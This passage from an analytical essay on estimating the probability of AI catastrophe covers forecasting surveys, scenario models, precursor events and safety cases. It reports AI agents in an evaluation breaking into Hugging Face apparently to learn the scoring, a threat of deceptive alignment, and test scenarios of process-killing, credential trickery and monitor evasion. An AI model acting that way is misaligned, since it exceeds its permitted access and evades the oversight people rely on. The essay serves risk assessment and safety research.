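Months of discussion changed few minds. Some participants complained of careless answers, including forecasts that gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Because the results won't be known until 2100, the organisers scored people partly on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. According to Longterm Wiki, those who were better at this gave lower estimates of the risk, but predicting other participants' forecasts well is weak evidence of understanding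 AI.

In spring 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and everyone in the concerned group was an expert. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 as 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. The definition required extinction or a near-total collapse of the population, so a takeover that left many people alive might not count. The ordinary average of the two estimates is 10%, while the geometric average of the odds, which some forecasters prefer, gives 1.7%. Reporting only one of these averages would describe a view that neither group holds.

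AI Impacts, a research group, went for a much larger sample. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers took part in October of that year. All had published at leading AI venues. The organisers gave each respondent who reached this part of the survey one of three questions about extinction, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results:

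- "Future AI advances" causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment": median 5%, mean 16.2%, from 1,321 people.
- Human *inability to control* future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome: median 10%, mean 19.4%, from 661 people.
- Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years: median 5%, mean 14.4%, from 655 people.

Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more probable of the two. But the median answer was twice as high among respondents who read the narrower description. The difference between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey had produced the same medians. Describing a specific route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. The first question covers all of the future and the third covers only a century,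 but their medians are the same, so many respondents may have paid little attention to the time horizon.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people who already fear extinction.

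A commenter on a post by AI Impacts pointed out that only 15% of those invited to take the survey had replied, and that researchers who don't worry about the subject may have ignored the invitation. The commenter also granted that the organisers had taken steps against this bias and had found no sign that people skipped particular questions because of their views. In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Its precautions make gross bias less likely. But a view held by half the respondents comes from only 7.5% of those invited, and we can't tell from the survey whether the researchers who didn't reply would have answered the same way.

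The format of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. Someone who has to type a percentage will probably choose a round number like 1 or 5 rather than 0.000001, even if the smaller number is closer to what they believe. Means are especially sensitive to such answers. If 99 people believe that a risk is one in 100 million and one careless person types 10, the mean is 0.1%, which is 100,000 times what the other 99 believe.

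*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a version of the first AI Impacts question by choosing from ranges. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The effect of the answer format can't be isolated, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, the question had an extra qualification, and more than two years had passed since the AI Impacts survey. The result still shows how far a median can move when the sample and the questionnaire both change.

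### The estimates of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. From May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked panelists for the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, according to its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Catastrophe again means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute also asked what they would expect if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, leaving AI a capable assistant, or rapid, producing AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

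In September the Forecasting Research Institute began to put similar questions to language models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that the institute reports the median forecast of the four models that score highest on an index of general capability, with only one model allowed from each family. On September 10 the four were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The event they forecast was the death of at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause.

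| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Same experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Same experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four language models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The individual models' estimates for 2050 varied fivefold, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The models' estimate for the next 12 months was 0.01%.

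The definition does not fit catastrophic misalignment well. It includes misuse, such as an engineered plague, and leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which few people die. The institute asks the models about disempowerment in a separate question.

All of these estimates far exceed Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year. The models' figure for the next 12 months is 10,000 times the limit. The experts' 0.3% by 2030 comes to about 0.07% a year, nearly 70,000 times the limit. Even the sceptics' 2023 estimate of 0.12% by 2100 comes to more than 1,000 times the limit. Russell's limit is for extinction, and a looser one might suit the death of a tenth of humanity, but it would have to be more than 1,000 times looser to make even the lowest of these estimates acceptable.

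A single percentage also doesn't show how confident an expert is that the risk is below a given limit, which a tolerance claim needs. One expert might think there is a 95% chance that alignment is easy and carries no risk, and a 5% chance that catastrophe is certain. Another might think that every plausible future carries a 5% risk. Both would answer "5%", but the first is 95% confident that the risk is below any limit, however strict, while the second is sure that it is above any limit lower than 5%. Since a risk can't exceed 100%, nobody whose overall estimate is 5% can be more than about 95% confident that the true risk is tiny. To learn how confident experts are, an organiser would have to ask them for a distribution over the risk, as Cooke did for valves.

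Panels can also define "catastrophic" differently, which makes their estimates hard to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These estimates are far higher than 0.3% by 2030, but *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* shows that the study counted any outcome with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as catastrophic. A bad hurricane can cause that much financial loss.

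The two studies are still hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The institute's panel used a lower threshold, AI events that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and gave no more than a 25% chance of one by 2031. (For 2050, the median expert's estimate is 62% and the median superforecaster's is 70%.) Both groups of experts can be right only if the 18 risks overlap heavily, so that one event counts as many of them. Otherwise at least one group is badly calibrated, and we may learn which in the next few years.

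Even careful organisers can misreport experts' answers. In 2025 the institute gave 23% as its experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (the panel's name) explains. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out.

### Forecasters who can be scored

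Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but their recent record on AI is poor. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

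Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the institute's panel, expected faster AI progress than most of its members. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters still gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year.

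An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so one such miss proves little. Here there are many misses, most in the same direction, but they share a cause, so they amount to fewer independent errors than it seems. Progress sped up after 2024, and forecasters, including Todd, gave too much weight to the older, slower trend. Others expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

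Forecasters who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the danger, because their risk estimates depend partly on how soon powerful systems arrive. The experts' estimate for 2050 is five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow, and their estimate for 2030 is more than 12 times higher. But benchmark forecasts do not test beliefs about how hard such systems will be to align, so a researcher who was wrong about FrontierMath could still be right that alignment will be easy.

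The usual scoring rules are also nearly blind to errors about rare events. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the average penalty above the best possible score is

(*f* − *p*)².

Under the Brier score, forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds no more to the expected penalty than forecasting 49.1% when it is 50%. A forecaster could therefore underestimate the probability of every rare disaster tenfold and still have an excellent record. Other scoring rules penalize the same error more heavily, but the forecaster won't incur the heavier penalty unless one of the rare events happens.

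Language models now have good forecasting records too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. Alexander accepts that AI forecasters equal the best humans on ordinary questions, but it isn't known how their skill declines on other kinds.

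About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did much worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen *if* something else does, and researchers there still thought the models were behind the best humans. Causal questions are even harder, because two events can occur together without one causing the other. The institute is studying both kinds in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Catastrophe forecasts depend heavily on conditional and causal judgements, but nobody can test these by replaying real events.

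### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Averaging helps because forecasters' separate mistakes partly cancel. It does nothing about mistakes they have in common. If *n* forecasters make equally large errors, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as good as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, four forecasters are worth 1.6 independent ones and a thousand are worth just under two. However many more join, they never reach two.

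Infectious-disease modelling provides an example with known outcomes. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines an American ensemble of COVID-19 forecasts whose error was 0.66 times that of a simple baseline. The ratio for the best single model was 0.67, so combining the models barely improved on it. The paper calculates that unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have reduced the ratio to about 0.03. That seems too low, because the paper divides by the number of models, but an ensemble's error shrinks with the square root of that number when the models' errors are independent. Using the square root would give roughly 0.15, which is still far better than 0.66.

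Experts on AI can easily share errors because they read the same papers and attend the same conferences. Many people work on AI safety because they already thought the danger was great, and sceptics may avoid the field because they thought it was small. A panel drawn from either group will agree more than the evidence warrants. If panel members also ask chatbots for help, even their private answers are no longer independent of one another or of the language models' forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI forecasts as a new form of social influence, a single authoritative source that many people consult in private.

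Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than researchers' estimates do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models the first of the AI Impacts questions, word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Newer models' estimates varied even less but were no higher.

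A few of Kauk's findings suggest that the models' answers are more than repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models allowed to reason for longer gave about the same best guess but a higher upper bound. Kauk considers whether capable models are starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but says the data don't show this.

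The simpler explanation for the models' agreement is that they have read the same things. The survey question and its published answers were probably in the training data, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also train models to sound measured on disputed subjects, which would favour an answer like 10%. One could test whether shared reading explains the agreement by training a model without the published estimates and asking it the same question. Until someone does, the 241 answers may provide little more evidence than one or two independent answers would.

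*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that a crowd needs weakly correlated errors, which a wide spread of estimates doesn't guarantee. The estimates for 2050 from the institute's four models span a fivefold range, but all four could still be far too high or far too low for the same reason. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 AI forecasters scored 12 points per question below the professionals, while the ten best almost matched them. The organisers could identify the ten best only because the questions had resolved.

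### Whether policy should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. They say a forecast can rest on past cases or a well-tested theory, and AI extinction has neither. That leaves subjective judgement, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at judging events this rare. They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do should give them reasons they can examine, and that a number from someone's intuition doesn't qualify. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

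Defenders of forecasting reply that a government can't avoid making the judgement by refusing to write it down. For illustration, say that delaying a powerful model by a year would cost $200 billion in lost benefits. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people, at a modest $1 million per life, would cost $800 trillion. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than

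$200 billion ÷ $800 trillion = 1 in 4,000.

A regulator who allows the release is acting as though the delay would achieve less than that, even if no one has stated a probability. If the regulator states one, others can dispute it.

People seem to make such comparisons when asked. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

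The defenders are right that the judgement is unavoidable, but the example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. If the delay would remove one-hundredth of whatever risk there is by 2100, the sceptics' 0.12% implies that it lowers the probability by about 1 in 83,000, and the regulator should allow the release. The expert panel's 5% implies a reduction of 1 in 2,000, and the concerned group's 20% a reduction of 1 in 500, so the regulator should wait under either estimate. The decision depends entirely on which group the regulator believes, and no record of resolved forecasts can yet settle that. The objection is strongest in cases like this one. It is much weaker against a cheap precaution, such as better security for model weights, which even the sceptics' figure might justify.

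## Scenario models and precursor events

A scenario model breaks an unprecedented event into steps that people can judge separately. An expert who can't estimate the probability of an AI takeover may still have useful opinions about whether companies will build a certain kind of system, or whether engineers could shut down one that misbehaved. Fault trees break down aircraft failures in the same way, but engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail.

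If a catastrophe requires events A, B and C in turn, its probability is

Pr(A) × Pr(B, given A) × Pr(C, given A and B).

This rule is exact even when the events depend on one another, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier events having happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI systems which seek power in unintended ways cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for *advanced capability*, *agentic planning* and *strategic awareness*.

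| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
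| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Separate numbers make the reasoning easier to dispute. Carlsmith leaves a 35% chance that the trillion-dollar damage never happens, partly because smaller failures would probably come first and provoke a response. A trillion dollars is also only about six Hurricane Katrinas, a long way from the end of human control, so the next premise gets just 40%. Someone who disagrees can change one figure and keep the rest. For example, a reader in 2026 who considers the first two premises settled, because companies already sell capable agents, would get

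0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. For the original estimate, low and high inputs gave results from about 0.1% to 40%, and the central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on Carlsmith's mood.

### When several steps shift together

Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises turned out to be true. The resulting error can be large. Suppose that alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and that three of the premises depend on which it is:

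| | Hard | Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Permanent loss of power | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Product of all six premises | 14.2% | 1.0% | 7.6% |

The averages for the three premises match Carlsmith's figures, but the risk is 7.6% instead of 5.1%. An assessor who applied the rule properly would also get 7.6%. Learning that safe systems are much harder to build makes it more likely that alignment is hard, which raises the probability of trillion-dollar damage from 65% to 72.5%. That damage is further evidence that alignment is hard, so the probability of a permanent loss of power rises from 40% to 53%. Someone who judges each step by itself misses both increases.

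Positive correlation between steps raises the average risk more when there are more steps and more uncertainty about each one. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 10%. If the steps vary independently, the average risk is 1.6%. If they are all high or all low together, it is 26.6%. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

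The number of steps can also bias the estimate. If six steps each have a true probability of 99%, all six will happen 94% of the time, but an assessor who is reluctant to go above 90% for any of them will report 53%. To check for this, Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer premises. However, combining premises into a single judgement can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

### Routes left out

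The 5.1% covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. Carlsmith points out that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. A quiet takeover might also happen without causing a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises, and leaves out catastrophes from other forms of misalignment.

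The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk, but showing that the risk is tolerable requires an upper bound. Suppose a developer eliminated every route in its model but overlooked one with an annual risk of one in 10,000. The total would still be 10,000 times Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year. Analysts can keep adding routes to the model, but doing so can't show that the list is complete.

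### Distributions instead of single values

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates replaced the single values with a spread of opinion. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's steps that took the invention of the AI as given and had no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, the essay's headline figure.

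Results cluster at the low end because one low answer makes the product low, and no high answer can offset it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a final answer of 100% would leave that figure unchanged.

The mathematics doesn't support Bates's conclusion that people interested in AI risk have overestimated it. When independent quantities are multiplied, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the simulated risks still average about 18.7%. The ordinary average is also the one that matters for a bet. Suppose an insurer covers many boiler designs and thinks each is equally likely to have a failure rate of one in 100 or one in 10,000. It will pay out on about one boiler in 200. Premiums based on the geometric mean, one in 1,000, would ruin the insurer.

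Some forecasters prefer geometric averages for combining experts who disagree, but Bates's procedure mixes parts of different experts' views. It can pair one expert's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containing a rogue system. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

The survey is more useful for showing where respondents disagree. The answers of the 14 self-described experts multiply to 29.6%. These experts differed most from the whole group on whether a system that had gained some power would go on to disempower humanity (75.9% against 57.0%). This step accounts for a little over half of the gap in the final estimates, not almost all of it as Bates says, but it is still the best one to debate first.

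A distribution can also be used to make a tolerance claim. If one accepts these 42 people's opinions as a guide, one can be about 51% confident that the risk is below 3%. These opinions offer almost no support for a limit like Russell's, because the very low results that Bates mentions are around one in a million.

### Adapting the engineers' methods

AI developers have no parts with known failure rates to put into an event tree. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that a capable AI system might discover a way to fail that the tree doesn't include. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

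The framework starts with a list of what a system can do, which subjects it knows about and what it has access to. Assessors trace paths from these to harms in society, choose broad bands for the likelihood and severity of each harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Bands that span orders of magnitude avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows with each step. If three successive steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three is between one in a million and one in 1,000.

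Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a more numerical method, developed at the organisation SaferAI. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a large part of the risk.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
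4. Choose indicators of what AI adds, such as benchmark scores.
5. Have experts estimate how a model with given scores would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

With invented numbers, suppose that 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs $5 million. The baseline is

100 × 10 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million a year.

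If an AI model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the damage rises to $400 million.

Murray and colleagues first developed the method for cyberattacks because AI is already increasing that risk and the damage can be measured in dollars. Cybercrime also existed before AI, so analysts have a baseline. If the model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the annual figures show no change, they can look for the mistake.

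Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control too. But without AI, the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero, so the third step gives no baseline risk to multiply. The "attackers" would be the AI systems themselves, and how often they would try to take control is what people disagree about. The method also excludes diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects over time, which probably rules out a gradual handover of decisions to machines.

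### A narrow interval from narrow assumptions

The last step uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from a range the analyst has chosen, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how much uncertainty about the inputs affects the answer.

A model of human loss of control over AI, published in June 2026, shows how misleading that spread can be. It takes the form of a bow-tie diagram, with the feared event in the middle, threats and preventive barriers on the left, and consequences on the right. One of the six threats is that an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims until it is able to act on its own. The model gives this threat a probability of 20% by 2070 and assigns it three barriers, with failure probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%. The contribution is

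0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%.

Adding up the six threats and running 1,000 simulations gave a median probability of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

Experts differ by tens of percentage points on this question, but the study's interval is only about three points wide. It is narrow mainly because each simulation draws every input independently, so a high value for one barrier is usually offset by a low value for another. In the study's sensitivity test, setting all six threats to the bottom or top of their ranges moved the result to 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the interval. Setting the barriers to their extremes as well gives about 4% or 30%. If a system could get past every barrier, the result would depend only on the six threats, whose probabilities add up to 89%.

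Running a million simulations instead of 1,000 would estimate the ends of the interval more precisely, but it wouldn't add any information about AI. The analysts drew their inputs from the literature on AI risk, including Carlsmith's premises and the AI Impacts surveys, often by loose inference. For example, they derived an 18% chance of dangerous power-seeking partly from a survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction. They found that their result agreed with expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because they had built the model from expert estimates.

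### Pricing a catastrophe that has not happened

Every model so far begins with a list of scenarios that people have to come up with. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose making this a regular job. One team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. The writers and underwriters would repeat the exercise, learning from each other's work.

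Their mathematical model divides catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. An estimate based only on history gives the first two groups no weight. Writing a scenario moves it out of the first group and lets an underwriter price it. In the simplest version, catastrophes of a given kind arrive at random at an average rate λ per year, and each causes a loss *Z*, so that

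expected annual loss = λ × average *Z*.

A disaster with an annual probability of one in 10,000 and a cost of $2 trillion would have an expected cost of $200 million a year, even if the historical record contained nothing like it.

Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to work independently of the writers. That seems wise, because a vivid story can make an event seem more probable than it is, as probably happened in the AI Impacts surveys. Carpenter and colleagues also expect detailed scenarios to make people less pessimistic, since a frightening scenario may look implausible once someone has to explain each step.

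In the AI Frontiers article *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) recommends that the US government extend to AI an exercise it already runs for terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2024 scenario, a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The Treasury specified the time of day, amount of explosive and wind direction, and insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and claims for injured workers.

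That exercise estimates the loss if the attack happens but not λ, the probability of the attack, which is the quantity missing for AI. *Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters could estimate it, but their skill at this comes from markets in which mistakes cost money. An insurer that underprices house fires soon learns of the mistake from its claims. Nobody would collect on a policy against human extinction, so an underwriter who put the probability of extinction at one in a million would face no penalty for being wrong by a factor of 10,000. Pricing exercises are more promising for smaller AI disasters, such as a long outage at a major cloud provider, where insurers would have claims to pay.

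### Counting events that stop short

Nuclear regulators learn about core damage partly from precursors, which are actual events that complete part of a sequence leading to core damage. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and shut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence melted about half the core at Three Mile Island.

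The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed such events systematically since 1979. Its analysts take what went wrong as given, leave the equipment that worked at its usual failure rate, and use a model of the plant to calculate the conditional probability of core damage. Adding these up gives an estimate of the accident rate:

core damage frequency ≈ sum of conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years observed.

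The imaginary plant loses grid power once in 50 years, and each time there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its diesels and its operators both fail. A fleet of 100 such plants would have about 20 grid failures in ten years. At 1 in 10,000 each, their conditional probabilities add up to 0.002 over 1,000 reactor-years, or two in a million per reactor-year, the same rate the event tree gives.

If the diesels had also failed during one of those 20 events, that event's conditional probability of a meltdown would be one in ten, the chance that the operators fail to restore power. The estimated meltdown frequency would rise about fiftyfold, to one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The event tree predicted such a double failure only once in 50,000 reactor-years, so analysts would have good reason to doubt its figure for the diesels. Precursors can reveal this kind of error long before a core melts.

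The method can go wrong even for reactors. Analysts who count both a grid failure and a faulty diesel generator found during maintenance may count the same accident sequence twice. Any mistakes in the plant model also carry over into the conditional probabilities. In 2002 inspectors at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. Analysts estimated the conditional probability of core damage at about six in 1,000, which required them to judge how long the lining would have held.

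An AI version would need a definition of a precursor, a duty to report such events, a measure of how much AI use they arose from, and failure rates for the remaining barriers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, mainly so that insurers can learn how often losses occur and how large they are. The database would be modeled on aviation's voluntary reporting system. Voluntary reports are good for discovering new hazards but poor for estimating rates, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Misalignment adds a further difficulty because a system with the wrong aims, unlike a stuck valve, might have a reason to conceal the problem.

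The clearest candidate for an AI precursor event occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The agents therefore pursued an aim their developers had not intended, got past the limits on their actions, and entered another organisation's computers, all of which are early steps in many AI takeover scenarios. The later steps did not follow, and people remained in control.

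For a catastrophe to have followed in July 2026, the agents would have needed a reason to seek lasting control, a way to keep running after discovery, and enough resources to withstand a determined human response. One analyst might argue that the agents would have stopped as soon as they understood the scoring, and put the conditional probability of catastrophe at one in ten million. Another might say that they went only as far as their task gave them reason to go, that a more capable system with a longer task would go further, and that the probability is closer to one in 1,000. Analysts of Davis-Besse could consult a model of the plant and the properties of steel, but there are no failure rates for the barriers that remained in July 2026. It isn't clear whether a barrier stopped the agents or they had no use for more power.

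If one such event happened each year, the analysts' figures would imply annual risks of one in ten million and one in 1,000. Even the lower figure is ten times Russell's limit. To keep the annual risk within that limit, the conditional probability would have to be below one in 100 million, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify so small a number. Fixing the weaknesses that allowed the break-in should make a repeat rarer, but developers would then need evidence about how much rarer.

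### Testing the components

Waiting for real precursors is slow and dangerous, so Huang, Zhang and colleagues staged artificial ones in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026). They assumed that loss of control requires a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. They divided these three factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, hacking skill and deception, and measured them with 29 sets of tests. A model's loss-of-control score is the product of its scores on the three factors.

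They then ran 13 models through 400 longer test cases in contained environments, based on 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent short of memory could kill another agent's process. In another, an agent could trick a more privileged agent into handing over its login. A model failed a case if it carried out the harmful act and a monitoring model didn't notice. Across the 13 models, the loss-of-control score correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate. When the researchers compared each model on each scenario separately, the correlation was 0.57.

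This is useful evidence that short tests that use few resources can identify the models most likely to misbehave in longer tests. The scores also helped the researchers decide what to fix. They cut one model's failure rate from 32% to 22% by training it against its weakest points and warning the monitor about its most common methods of evasion.

The correlation of 0.84 is uncertain because it comes from only 13 models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Even if the models are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The researchers also built each scenario by combining one aspect from each of the three factors, so the scores and the scenarios partly measure the same things. Some scenarios nearly order the agent to misbehave. In one, its standing instructions tell it to hide a copy of a malicious program before deleting the original. Obeying shows that a model will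 follow a bad instruction, not that it will form a dangerous aim of its own.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score against simulations rather than real losses of control. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, but the scores aren't probabilities, so 0.17 doesn't mean a 17% chance of catastrophe. The correlation of 0.84 shows how well the scores track differences in failure rates between models, but it doesn't depend on how high those rates are. It would be the same if the rates in real use were proportional to those in the simulations but averaged one in ten billion, so it can't show whether any of the models meets a limit.

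## Confidence in safety arguments

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have test scores, an operating record and some expert opinions, none of which is enough to decide on alone. A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. British regulators have long required safety cases from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and some AI developers now publish documents that resemble them.

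### From claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports the smallest ones with evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about AI-assisted cyberattacks, with invented details. One claim in it is that if criminals start using a new type of attack, the developer will detect it and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this one: monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day, staff then revise the safety case, and if they find the system unsafe, an emergency protocol takes it offline within a day.

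These three claims don't quite prove the seven-day claim, because a week could pass between one step and the next. Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires the writer to state the missing assumption, that the steps follow one another without delay, as a *side-claim*. The conclusion then follows by simple logic, and a critic can see which statements to attack. Evidence needs side-claims too, since a successful test of the emergency protocol supports the third claim only if the test resembled a real emergency.

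A defeater is a reason to doubt a step or a piece of evidence in a safety argument. It may be evidence that a claim is false, a flaw in the supporting data, or a reason why sound data don't support the claim. For example, an emergency protocol might work in a test, but executives might not follow it when it means switching off a profitable product.

In Assurance 2.0, a single serious defeater makes a claim "unsupported", along with every claim above it in the case. A doubt that nobody can settle has the same effect. The developer has to refute the defeater or change the system or the argument. Only minor doubts may remain, and the developer must assess the risk they pose and openly accept it. This is stricter than a scoring system in which many good results could outweigh one bad one.

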